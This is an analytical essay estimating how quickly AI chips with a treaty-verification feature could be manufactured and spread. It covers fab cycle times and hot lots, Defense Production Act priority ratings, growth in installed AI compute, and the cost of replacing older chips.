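Factory managers also track the X-factor, which is the cycle time divided by the time a wafer would take if it never waited. On the semiconductor forum SemiWiki, a member called jms_embedded combined published X-factors of 3 to 5 with one to two days per layer, and worked out that actual processing takes 5 to 16 hours per layer. Wafers also spend some of that processing time waiting. Leachman points out that a lithography machine may need a minute for each wafer, yet the lot can stay there for 45 minutes because no wafer leaves until all are done.

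Queues form because lots arrive unevenly and machines break down or need adjustment. For a single machine with random arrivals and varying job lengths, the standard formula is

average wait = average processing time × *u* ÷ (1 − *u*),

where *u* is the share of the time that the machine is busy. With a job that takes an hour, the average wait is one hour if the machine is busy half the time, three hours at 75%, nine at 90% and 19 at 95%. The wait grows so steeply because a machine can work off a backlog only in its spare time, and at 95% it has three minutes to spare in every hour. Real factories do better than this at the same level of use, since several identical machines often share a queue and software plans the order of work. But their queues also grow faster and faster as they approach full capacity.

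According to EmbeddedRelated, an engineering site, a factory can easily bring its cycle time close to the minimum by making fewer chips. That is a poor option in 2026. TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometer wafers a month in the second quarter and still couldn't meet demand, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight* (2026). With a four-month cycle time, about 640,000 to 700,000 of these wafers would be in production at once. To halve every customer's cycle time without losing output, TSMC would have to keep half as many wafers in production, which would require spare machines.

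### What a hot lot can skip

A hot lot is a batch of wafers that goes to the front of the queue at every machine. It avoids most of the waiting but still needs all the processing.

If the ordinary 120-day lot has an X-factor of 4, in the middle of the forum member's range, each layer takes 36 hours, of which nine are processing and 27 are waiting. In the single-machine formula, an X-factor of 4 means the machine is busy 75% of the time. A hot lot would still wait for the machine to finish any lot already inside, which takes just under seven hours on average. Adding the nine hours of processing gives about 16 hours, or 0.66 days, per layer.

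The same arithmetic applies to a metal-layer respin that starts from held wafers, whose transistors are already complete. The table assumes that half of the 80 layers are wiring.

| Lot | Layers still to process | Days per layer | Days in the factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lot | 80 | 1.5 | 120 |
| Hot lot | 80 | 0.66 | 53 |
| Metal-layer respin, ordinary | 40 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Metal-layer respin, hot | 40 | 0.66 | 26 |

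With no waiting, the full process would take 30 days and the respin would take 15. A factory could get closer to those limits by keeping each machine empty until the hot lot arrives, but it would lose production.

These results depend a good deal on the X-factor. A reader commented under the Semiconductor Engineering article that good factories often aim for cycle times of two to three times the theoretical minimum. If the X-factor is 2.5, processing takes up more of the 120 days, and the hot lot would take about 77 days instead of 53.

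The held wafers have to exist before anyone knows whether they will be useful, but they are a cheap precaution. Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the price of an advanced wafer at $20,000 to $30,000, so holding back a lot of 25 would cost $500,000 to $750,000 even at full price. A crash program should hold back wafers from every early batch.

### Could a different kind of factory be faster?

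Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, is trying to shorten the processing itself. Ordinary factories process wafers in batches at some steps, whereas Rapidus processes them one at a time throughout. Van Gerven reports that Rapidus promises a cycle time of 50 days for 2-nanometer chips, and 15 days for hot lots. For an 80-layer chip, 15 days would mean four and a half hours per layer, half the processing time assumed above.

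In a presentation for Rapidus, Ishimaru showed an older simulation in which single-wafer machines and smaller lots substantially reduced cycle time. Rapidus had results from working 2-nanometer transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the factory, according to Converge Digest (2025). But a test transistor needs far less wiring than a complete AI chip, and a nearly empty factory has no queues. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* warns that handling wafers one at a time lowers the output of some machines and could lengthen production.

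Rapidus plans to begin mass production in 2027, and until then its production times are company targets. A crash program would also have trouble using Rapidus to make an existing chip, because a chip designed for TSMC's process needs a new physical layout before another company can make it. Rapidus is a more attractive option for a small security chip that sits beside the AI chip and is designed for Rapidus's process from the start.

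Software can help a little. Nvidia, TSMC and Synopsys have made certain mask calculations 40 to 60 times faster, Wang notes, but those calculations are done before the wafers enter the factory. Within the factory, AI has raised equipment output by 3% to 5% in selected uses, according to an industry analysis Wang cites. An increase of that size at a busy machine could shorten its queue noticeably, though it wouldn't change how long the machine needs for each wafer.

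### What priority costs everyone else

Hot lots are expensive by ordinary standards. In July 2024, DIGITIMES reported that Chinese customers were willing to pay TSMC 40% extra for "super hot runs". A later JPMorgan survey found customers offering 50% to 100% extra, according to Wccftech's *TSMC 3nm production capacity to almost reach limit by 2026*. At Futurum's wafer prices, doubling the price of a 25-wafer lot adds at most $750,000, which is a very good deal for a crash program if it saves two months. The factory may still refuse, since TSMC doesn't guarantee hot lots even to customers who pay the premium, according to Culpium's *TSMC's N2 Node is Almost Booked Out for the Next Two Years*.

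One reason to refuse a hot lot is that it delays other customers' lots, because priority doesn't make any machine faster. SEMI's *Maximize Your Manufacturing Efficiency* recommends showing managers how much hot lots delay regular ones, to persuade them to allow fewer.

The queueing example shows how the effect grows. The table gives the number of days an 80-layer chip spends in the factory, using the standard result for a machine that serves priority jobs first. As before, each layer takes nine hours of processing and the machine is busy 75% of the time.

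| Share of lots with priority | Hot lots | Ordinary lots |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 120 |
| 1% | 53 | 121 |
| 10% | 54 | 127 |
| 60% | 71 | 194 |
| 90% | 99 | 307 |
| All | 120 | – |

If hot runs took up 1% of capacity, other customers would hardly notice. The JPMorgan survey put them at about 10% of TSMC's capacity, which in this simple model delays everyone else by a week. The 60% row approximates giving priority to every AI chip on TSMC's 3-nanometer lines, since SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* estimates that AI takes just under 60% of those lines' output in 2026. Phone and computer chips would then take more than six months, and the AI chips would lose part of their advantage because they would be queueing behind each other.

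The prioritized chips would start arriving after 71 days instead of 120, a one-time gain of seven weeks. After that, the factory would make the same number each month as before, unless it also gave AI chips a larger share of its machines. A year's output of AI chips therefore depends mostly on capacity, which TSMC can't add quickly. In *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called supply "very tight" and scheduled production at three new 3-nanometer factories for the first half of 2027, the second half of 2027 and 2028. He added that TSMC doesn't favor some customers over others, a policy that a crash program would need it to suspend, voluntarily or under a government order.

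Engineering samples are a much easier request. A wafer has room for about 60 chips the size of Nvidia's H100, so one lot of 25 wafers could produce up to 1,500 chips. Many would have defects, but that would leave plenty for the designers and for several teams hired to attack the chips.

The program would also need to book manufacturing capacity. Culpium reports that TSMC's customers now must pay for capacity around six months before manufacturing starts, so they must decide what they want as much as a year before delivery. A new organization without a booking could lose those six months. Nvidia could avoid most of the delay by using capacity it has already booked to make the modified chip, which is another reason to build the feature with an established chip company.

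### After the wafer

The Semiconductor Industry Association estimates that assembly, packaging and testing take another six weeks, for a total of up to 26 weeks, according to EMSNow. This is consistent with Culpium's figure of four to six months for manufacturing and packaging at TSMC.

Most leading AI chips depend on CoWoS, TSMC's method of mounting processors and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a common base with very dense wiring. It has been in short supply throughout 2026. In July, Wei described capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply was still short in September, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of TSMC's advanced processing and packaging. Nvidia had reportedly booked 800,000 to 850,000 wafers' worth of CoWoS for 2026 (Wccftech,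 *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*).

TSMC is expanding, and Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, reports market talk of 200,000 wafers a month next year. New packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* put the wait at eight months in October. This wait delays new capacity but not a single lot of samples, which needs only a short time on machines that are already running.

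Memory chips are made in separate factories with their own queues. Z2Data's *9 Semiconductor Lead Times That Exemplify the Chip Market Right Now* reports that lead times for DDR5, the ordinary memory in servers, are close to their all-time high. High-bandwidth memory comes from the same few large manufacturers, and TSMC makes some of the chips at the bottom of the memory stacks on its crowded 3-nanometer lines. A verification feature in the processor doesn't require changing the memory, so the program can set aside stacks meant for the older version of the chip while the new wafers are still in the factory. Memory therefore shouldn't delay the samples, but it could easily limit how many chips are made after them.

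Testing can begin before packaging. Engineers touch tiny probes to the chips while they are still on the wafer to find out which ones work, and they could also try out a license check or an operation counter for the first time at this stage. After packaging, each chip goes through final production tests for manufacturing defects. Wang (the hardware researcher) explains that engineers need to do separate work to find out whether the design behaves correctly across different software, temperatures and voltages, and whether it will last.

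Manufacturers might be able to shorten production testing by dropping some of the tests. Wang cites a study at the chip company NXP of products that undergo 41 to 164 tests each, which proposed dropping 42% to 74% of the tests for some of those products. But the percentage of time saved could be different because the tests vary in length. Dropping tests could also let more defective chips through, which is a bad risk to take with a security block.

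### From tape-out to a tested chip

The remaining step is making the masks. Semiconductor Engineering cites a survey in which mask makers expected each mask to take about nine and a half days at 10 and 7 nanometers. Mask shops work on several masks at a time, and the factory can start on the bottom layers while the shop finishes the masks for the top ones, so ten days is a reasonable estimate for the wait before the factory can start processing wafers.

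The table adds up the stages in days, on the assumption that priority handling can halve the usual six weeks for packaging and testing. This assumption is a guess, but a modest one for a few hundred samples.

| Stage | Ordinary lot | Hot lot | Metal-layer respin as a hot lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| First masks | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wafer processing | 120 | 53 | 26 |
| Packaging, assembly and production tests | 42 | 21 | 21 |
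| Total | 172 | 84 | 57 |

The shortest defensible time from tape-out to a tested part is therefore about 12 weeks for a new design, compared with nearly six months for an ordinary lot. With the lower X-factor of 2.5, the hot lot would need 15 weeks. A planner who promises less than 12 weeks is assuming either that machines will be kept idle to wait for the program's wafers or that Rapidus will meet its targets.

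A chip still needs a lot of work between a tested sample and volume production. Futurum estimates that reaching a commercial yield at advanced nodes now takes about a year after tape-out, up from three to six months with older processes. Chips are now larger and more complicated, and engineers have to adjust the process until enough of each wafer works. A minor variant of a chip already in production should reach that yield much sooner, because engineers have already made most of those adjustments.

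The 12-week total is also possible only if the first version is good enough, which is rare for a custom chip. If the engineers need 30 days to find a flaw, correct it and check the correction, a full respin adds 30 + 84 = 114 days, even with priority at every stage. That brings the total to 198 days, or six and a half months. With ordinary lots, the respin adds 202 days and the total is just over a year.

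If the flaw is in the wiring and the factory has held wafers ready, a metal-layer respin with priority adds 87 days. That is only 27 days less than the full respin, because the masks, packaging and diagnosis take just as long. Engineers can save some of the 30 days by continuing to simulate the design while the first wafers are in the factory, so that corrections for some flaws are ready when the samples arrive. They can't do this for a flaw that shows up only in the finished chip, such as a secret key that leaks through the chip's power use.

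## Can the government give these chips manufacturing priority?

The US government can legally move an order to the front of a factory's queue, but most of the factories that matter for AI chips are in Asia, outside its jurisdiction. The power comes from the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the three parts still in use. Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and fill them ahead of other work. Title III lets the government pay companies to expand production. Title VII contains definitions and some smaller powers, such as calling industry executives into government service. The government could once requisition property too, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog.

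### A rated order, step by step

The Commerce Department manages these priorities through the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, under which a supplier must normally accept a "rated" order and schedule it ahead of unrated ones. Suppose the Defense Department wants a 25-wafer lot of a modified Nvidia chip so that hired attackers can try to break the new feature.

1. The department confirms that it may rate the order. Commerce lets a few departments, including Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, issue ratings for approved programs. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Defense Priorities and Allocations System* gives military aircraft and ammunition as examples.
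2. It writes the order, with a rating, a required delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. A DO rating is the ordinary kind. DX is for the few programs that the Pentagon's leaders consider most urgent. A second symbol identifies the program, so "DO-A7" is an ordinary rated order for defense electronics. The A7 adds no priority of its own.
3. The supplier accepts or refuses in writing, within 15 working days for a DO order and 10 for a DX order. Both GE Aerospace's *Requirement 218 Rated Orders* (2012) and SkyWater Technology's *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025) list these deadlines. Some emergency orders have shorter ones. Commerce amended the regulations in July 2026, so a program should check the current text.
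4. The supplier rearranges its schedule if necessary. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated ones. Commerce can also issue a directive that outranks them all.
5. The supplier puts the same rating on its own orders for whatever it needs to fill this one, and its suppliers must do likewise. In this way the rating can travel from Nvidia to a factory and on to the companies that supply the factory's masks and chemicals.

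The delivery date matters as much as the rating. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Preferential scheduling* requires a supplier to change its schedule only if it would otherwise miss that date. In the earlier example, an ordinary lot took 172 days from tape-out to a tested chip and a hot lot took 84. An order due in 180 days can therefore stay in the ordinary queue, while one due in 84 days has to run as a hot lot. If the order is due in 40 days, the supplier must reject that date and offer the earliest one it can meet.

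A rated order can also take goods that a supplier is already making for someone else. This could help with a metal-layer respin, because the order could claim half-finished wafers of the right chip even if nobody had set any aside. An agency can add a rating to an existing order, which would help a program that began as an ordinary commercial purchase.

Some equipment doesn't normally qualify for a rating, but a supplier can ask for permission to rate its purchase if a rated order is late because the supplier lacks that equipment. With permission, a packaging plant could move up the waiting list for a new machine, though the manufacturer would still have to build it.

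The rules let a supplier refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, and no chip company supplies an AI chip that can prove it ran only inference last month. The government can therefore use a priority rating to speed up production of a chip that Nvidia has agreed to make, but it probably can't use one to make Nvidia design the chip. That would require an ordinary contract or a new law.

### Does verifying an agreement count as national defense?

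The Defense Production Act probably covers these chips, if the president wants it to. It applies to military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure, among other things. A passage quoted by The Conference Board, a business research group, also refers to the country's "national security and foreign policy objectives", and a treaty on AI would serve both.

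Equipment for checking whether a rival is secretly training a dangerous AI system fits the term "national defense" more easily than clean energy subsidies, which presidents have already stretched the term to cover. Farber (2026), in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?*, discusses how the Act covers renewable energy. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

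The program still needs approval. The existing category for defense electronics would fit chips the Pentagon buys for testing. It fits less well when a cloud company buys a million chips for its own data centers, and worse still when the chips are going to China. In those two cases, the Secretary of Homeland Security, who handles programs that are neither military nor energy-related, could declare in writing that the program is necessary for national defense. The president may also have to find that the chips are scarce and essential, and that the government can't get enough of them without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Neither finding would be difficult, because TSMC can't meet demand.

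A bill now before Congress, the DPA Modernization Act, would make the test stricter. According to the Congressional Research Service, it would let the president use priorities only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A government worried enough to start a crash program would probably be willing to declare an emergency, but the declaration could be awkward during negotiations with China.

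### Is the Act in force?

The law on manufacturing priority is in force as of December 5, 2026, but most of it expires on December 11. Congress postponed the expiration from September 30 in a stopgap spending law (Congressional Record, 2026), which the president signed on September 2 (White House, *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law*, 2026).

Another extension is likely. Congress has renewed the Act at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and it used the annual defense policy bill to do so last December. Senate leaders are preparing to combine this year's defense bill with another stopgap spending measure, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). That package could include an extension. The Modernization Act would keep the powers in force until September 2031. A House committee approved it 41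 to 0 in April, and in June its supporters proposed adding it to the defense bill.

The Act could also lapse again, as it did in October and November 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new rated contracts or add ratings to existing ones. The law firm Haynes Boone argues that they can probably still place rated orders under a broad contract that was already rated. A government that expects to need verification chips could therefore sign such a contract while the Act is in force and decide on quantities later.

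*Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that a few of the act's provisions never expire. One protects a company from lawsuits if it delays other customers' orders to fill a rated order. Another lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision, with some protection from antitrust law. Nvidia, AMD and Google could use this second provision to agree on a single specification for the feature, which might save more time than a rating would.

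Money may be a more immediate obstacle than the expiry date, because the buyer still has to pay for a rated order. The stopgap law bars the Defense Department from spending its temporary funds on producing anything new, and it also restricts new projects at other agencies. Until Congress passes a full budget or makes an exception, the program would have to use money left over from earlier years.

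### Paying for more capacity

Besides moving some wafers ahead of others, the government can use Title III of the Defense Production Act to help factories make more of them, by offering loans, loan guarantees, subsidies or a promise to buy the output. The Congressional Research Service reports that Congress has provided at least $13.1 billion for activities under the Act since fiscal year 2020, and that the Defense Department requested about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027. The current administration uses Title III mostly for minerals and energy. In October, for example, it announced funding to increase fuel refining, CBS News reported in *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* (2026).

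Under current law, Congress must approve any set of Title III purchases or subsidies worth more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall. Fifty million dollars would cover the $13 million to $23 million in labor for Petrie and Aarne's add-on device. It would also cover one set of 2-nanometer masks, but not two. A leading-edge factory costs tens of billions of dollars and takes years to build, so Title III can't relieve the shortage of advanced wafers in time for a crash program.

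The government can treat companies in certain foreign countries as domestic suppliers for this funding (Congressional Research Service, 2025). As of 2025, those countries included Canada, Britain and Australia, but not Taiwan or South Korea.

### Where the law stops

GE Aerospace tells its suppliers that the priority system "does not apply to international suppliers". A rating therefore stops applying when the work leaves the United States, which happens early in an AI chip's production.

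| Work | Where it happens in late 2026 | Does a rated order bind the supplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Design and sale of the chip | Nvidia, in California | Yes, for products it already supplies |
| 4-nanometer wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan and Arizona | Only in Arizona |
| 3-nanometer wafers | TSMC, in Taiwan | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea; Micron, mostly in Asia | Not the Korean companies; unclear for Micron's foreign plants |
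| Advanced packaging | Mostly TSMC, in Taiwan | No |
| Simple security chip for an add-on device | Could be a US factory | Yes |

TSMC has made 4-nanometer chips in Phoenix since late 2024, and Nvidia presented the first Blackwell wafer made there in October 2025. A rated order could therefore speed up wafer production for a modified Blackwell chip. The newer Vera Rubin generation uses a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC doesn't plan to run in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Intel also makes advanced chips in Arizona, but Nvidia's designs would need a new physical layout for Intel's process.

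Even the Blackwell wafers made in Phoenix have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a plant in Arizona that it planned to open in early 2028, and SK Hynix planned to start packaging memory in Indiana the same year. Until then, the government can use American law to speed up production in Phoenix, but the wafers could still be delayed at packaging in Taiwan.

Nvidia offers a partial way around this problem because it is an American company and has already booked a large share of TSMC's capacity. If Nvidia accepted a rated order, it would have to rearrange its own production to meet the delivery date, so it could give the program wafers, memory and packaging slots that it had reserved for other customers. One lot of 25 wafers is about 0.003% of the 800,000 or more that Nvidia reportedly booked for packaging in 2026. TSMC would not have to delay other companies'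 chips, but it could still refuse to run the lot faster than usual, so the program might have to wait the normal production time.

The United States would have to ask foreign governments and companies to shorten the waiting time. The Pentagon has security-of-supply arrangements with more than a dozen allies, including South Korea since 2023. Each government agrees to help the other's military get priority from its companies, but the companies' participation is generally voluntary. The arrangement with South Korea might help with memory for chips that the Pentagon buys, but it would be harder to apply to chips for commercial data centers.

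Taiwan was not among the partners through 2025, but it depends on the United States for its defense and has strong reasons to agree to a small request, such as priority for a few lots. Priority for every AI chip would be harder to grant, because it would cause long delays for phone and computer chips and hurt other customers of Taiwan's largest company.

An add-on device avoids much of this difficulty because its security processor is simple enough to be made in a factory with older equipment. SkyWater, an American company that manufactures chips for other firms, already has procedures for rated orders. If the program chose a processor that SkyWater or a similar factory could make, the priority would apply from wafer to finished part, provided that the packaging was also done in the United States.

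### Ratings during the pandemic

The government used ratings heavily in 2020 and 2021, first for medical equipment and then for vaccine supplies. In April 2020 it placed a $489 million rated order with General Motors for 30,000 ventilators, and the company delivered them all by the end of August. The rating could help GM and its partner, the ventilator company Ventec, get parts, but they were building an existing Ventec design and had begun work before the order arrived.

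By December 2020, officials had put priority ratings on 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies. The ratings helped manufacturers get scarce items such as filters and disposable bags for growing cells, but other buyers had to wait for the same items. That month, Horizon Therapeutics warned of a shortage of Tepezza, its drug for a disease that can damage eyesight, because rated vaccine orders had taken its production slots at the contract manufacturer Catalent. Supplies didn't resume until the following spring.

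The effects also reached other countries. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, publicly asked President Biden to allow exports of American raw materials. US officials correctly replied that there was no export ban, but American suppliers had to fill their rated orders first, which left less for other customers. In June the government removed the ratings for three vaccines it had not authorized for use in the US, partly to free up supplies for foreign manufacturers.

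A verification program could cause the same kind of trouble if it gave priority ratings to whole generations of chips, and the countries that lost out might include some whose cooperation the treaty needed. The program could largely avoid this by giving ratings only to samples and add-on devices until it had a design worth producing in volume.

### How much time priority saves

In the earlier schedule, a hot lot saved 88 days, 67 of them in the wafer factory. Nine months of design followed by an ordinary lot would take about 446 days, so full priority would save a fifth of the time. With 16 months of design, it would save only 13%. If the program got legal priority in Arizona but no help in Taiwan, it could count on saving only the 67 days in the wafer factory.

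Priority can also shorten the wait for masks, chemicals, memory and packaging slots when those are scarce. It can't shorten the weeks of processing that each wafer needs, the design work, or the testing by attackers who try to break the chip. For a few lots of samples, the program might get most of the benefit by paying TSMC's premium for hot runs. A legal right to priority becomes much more valuable in volume production, when the program wants machines that other customers have already booked, but that is also when the machines' location in Taiwan matters most.

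## How long until most AI computing has the feature?

If every AI chip made from tomorrow had a verification feature, those chips would provide most of the world's AI computing power in about nine months, assuming production keeps growing at its recent rate. But the older chips would still be running, and they could do more than a thousand large training runs at once. The parties to an agreement would therefore also have to replace, modify or track the older chips.

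### The installed base in 2026

Epoch AI, the research institute whose data Petrie and Aarne used, measures the world's AI computing in H100-equivalents. It calculates these by dividing each chip's peak speed by that of an Nvidia H100, according to its *AI Chip Sales*. One Nvidia B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s, and one of Google's older TPU v5e chips as about 0.2.

Epoch AI estimated that 20.2 million H100-equivalents were in operation on March 31, 2026. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same number for frontier AI chips, so their figure probably also measures computing power rather than physical chips. If the total grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, it would reach about 38 million by early December. That is enough to do more than 1,200 training runs at once like the earlier example, which used 30,000 H100s for 96 days.

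The 38 million figure is an extrapolation, but it fits the earlier data. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two. Going from 16 million to 20.2 million in three months is a growth rate of about 2.5 times a year.

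### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Suppose the installed base has computing power *C* on the day when every new chip starts to have the feature, and that the total then grows by a factor *g* each year. After *t* years the total is *C* × *g*^*t*. Nobody is making any more chips without the feature, so the old ones provide at most *C*. Their share is therefore at most

*C* ÷ (*C* × *g*^*t*) = 1 ÷ *g*^*t*.

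The actual share would be somewhat lower, because some old chips will break or go out of use.

In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If sales keep growing steadily, the installed base eventually grows at the same rate. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts the latest annual growth in total computing capacity at a similar factor of 2.6.

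The table shows the largest share that chips without the feature could have.

| Growth per year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 40% | 16% | 6% | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 2 times | 50% | 25% | 13% | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 1.5 times | 67% | 44% | 30% | 21 months | 5.7 years |
| 1.2 times | 83% | 69% | 58% | 3.8 years | 12.6 years |

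The slower rows are realistic. Sales growth has already fallen from roughly 6 times a year in 2023. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, though they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year and will be hard to keep multiplying. Petrie and Aarne also doubt that exponential growth can continue past 2030, because AI would start using a significant fraction of the world's electricity.

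New chips will provide half of all computing power before they make up half of all chips. If each new chip is twice as fast as the average old one, two-thirds of all chips will still lack the feature when new chips provide half the computing power. Inspectors and technicians have to deal with individual machines, so their work will shrink more slowly than the table suggests.

### What happened in earlier generations

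Nvidia's past products are a good test of the model. Its Ampere chips provided 4% of its total installed computing power in the second quarter of 2020 and 49% a year later, according to Epoch AI. Their successors, the Hopper chips, went from 3% to 49% between the first quarters of 2023 and 2024. Both changeovers took slightly longer than the ten months the formula gives for Nvidia's average growth of 2.3 times a year, partly because Nvidia kept selling the old generation for a while after the new one arrived.

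The same data help explain why Petrie and Aarne's figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years is so much longer. They estimated when an old generation stops being useful for frontier AI, which happens well after it falls below half of the total. Nvidia's Volta chips, which came before Ampere, still had 11% of the company's installed computing power 2.75 years after Ampere appeared in the data, and 4% a year after that. Petrie and Aarne's range is therefore roughly the time old chips take to fall to between 11% and 4% of the total. In the simple model, with growth of 2.5 times a year, old chips fall to those shares after 2.4 and 3.5 years.

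### If some new chips lack the feature

In the model, every chip company switches on the same day. If the share of new computing power with the feature instead rose steadily from zero to 100% over a year, half of all AI computing power would have it about 15 months after the first shipment. Installation could add a few weeks to six months.

It would take longer still if only some companies took part. If a fraction *p* of new computing power has the feature, its share of the installed base after *t* years is

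*p* × (1 − 1 ÷ *g*^*t*).

In January 2026, Nvidia's chips made up just over 60% of the total, according to Epoch AI. If Nvidia alone added the feature and kept 60% of new sales, the feature would take two years to reach half of the installed base and could never reach more than 60%. Nvidia's market share may also be shrinking, since shipments of Google's chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents. A crash program therefore needs at least Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and for a treaty with China it also needs Huawei.

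### If the agreement limits chip production

An agreement that restricts AI might also restrict chip factories, which would slow the changeover. When computing power grows 2.5 times a year, 60% of the installed base is less than a year old. If the agreement held production at the past year's level, new chips would need 1 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.7 years, or 20 months, to match the old ones in total computing power. If it halved production, they would need 40 months. If it stopped production, chips could get the feature only through a firmware update or an added device.

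Negotiators could avoid much of this delay by letting owners buy a new chip only when they hand in old ones of equal computing power for destruction. Total computing power would then stay constant, and at the past year's level of production, half of it would have the feature after ten months. Inspectors would have to watch the destruction, but this seems easier than monitoring the old chips for years.

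### Old chips that keep running

Old chips can provide a lot of computing power even when they are a small share of the total. Suppose the first chips with the feature ship two years from now and total computing power keeps growing 2.5 times a year. About 240 million H100-equivalents would lack the feature at that point. Three years later they would be 6% of the total, but if they all still worked, they could carry out about 8,000 of the example training runs at once.

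The best measure depends on the rule. If governments mainly want to stop anyone from secretly keeping up with the leading AI companies, the share of computing with the feature is the right measure, because a cheater with old chips would fall further behind each year. For a rule that forbids any training run above 10^26 operations, the right measure is the absolute amount of computing without the feature, which adding new chips doesn't reduce.

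Old chips stay in use until they fail or their owners retire them. Epoch AI assumes an average life of five years, but the evidence is uncertain. In one cluster of 18,688 older Nvidia chips, the average time between failures was 2.9 years per chip. Meta recorded 268 chip failures in 54 days while training a model on 16,384 H100s, or about one failure per chip every nine years. Technicians can repair some of these failures, so chips may last longer than either figure.

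Owners also have good reasons to keep old chips. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for running AI models appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power, and that the hourly price of renting a chip has risen by about 30% in 2026. The inference-only rule would let owners keep running models on old chips, so inspectors would have to keep checking them.

Old chips may matter less for a rule about AI agents than their computing power suggests. Agents need chips with a lot of memory and fast connections, and Li estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year. At that rate, the old chips' share of this capacity would fall to half in under six months and to about 5% in two years.

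### What forced replacement would cost

Governments could shorten the wait by paying owners to replace their chips early. Baker and colleagues' $120 billion estimate was reasonable for the H100 generation, since Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100 and H200 chips by the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. But the estimate covers only about a tenth of the computing power installed today.

Newer chips provide more computing power for the money. Epoch AI lists the B300 at $43,000, or about $17,000 per H100-equivalent, so multiplying the whole installed base by $30,000 would overstate the cost.

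| Chips to replace | H100-equivalents | Price of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker and colleagues' H100s, at their price | 4 million | $30,000 | $120 billion |
| The same H100s, replaced with B300s | 4 million | $17,000 | $68 billion |
| Everything running on March 31, 2026 | 20.2 million | $17,000 | $340 billion |
| Everything running in early December 2026 | 38 million | $17,000 | $650 billion |

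These totals cover only the chips. Many owners would also need new servers, though they could keep their buildings and would use about a fifth less electricity for the same computing power.

The $650 billion is about eight months of the world's spending on AI chips and data centers. A government might find the money in an emergency, but getting enough chips would be harder. Replacing everything would take 20 months of the world's output at the past year's production level, and packaging shortages make it hard to produce much more.

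The cost of replacing older chips nearly doubles with each year of delay, because the installed base is growing 2.5-fold a year while the price of computing power falls by a factor of about 1.3. If the feature first shipped two years from now, replacing every older chip would cost about $2.4 trillion.

### Cheaper ways to deal with old chips

Most of the lead times below come from the estimates reviewed earlier.

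| Option | Published lead time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programs and interviews | Little preparation | Depends on how many people know and whether they will talk |
| Registration and physical inspection | Can start immediately; under 1 year to set up | Owners have to admit inspectors and declare their chips |
| Slow network links between groups of chips | Under 1 year | Training methods may adapt |
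| Added devices | 2–4 or 2–5 years for the main FlexHEG designs | Somebody has to fit and protect millions of them |
| Concentration on the largest data centers | No separate estimate; inspections as above | Leaves out smaller sites |

Registration would start with a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that about 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US and Chinese governments could therefore register most of the world's chips without waiting for other countries.

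The remaining chips would be harder to find. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for an individual chip type is usually about twice the lower end, so its public estimates are too imprecise to show that 30,000 chips were missing. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' sales records, preferably with serial numbers, to compare with what owners declare.

Inspectors could also start quickly by concentrating on large data centers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI computing power. The largest in November was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents (Epoch AI counts nearby buildings as one site). If an agreement required owners to move their chips to monitored sites, existing buildings might have room for some of the chips. New buildings would take longer, although the largest data centers now go from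 empty land to operation in under two years.

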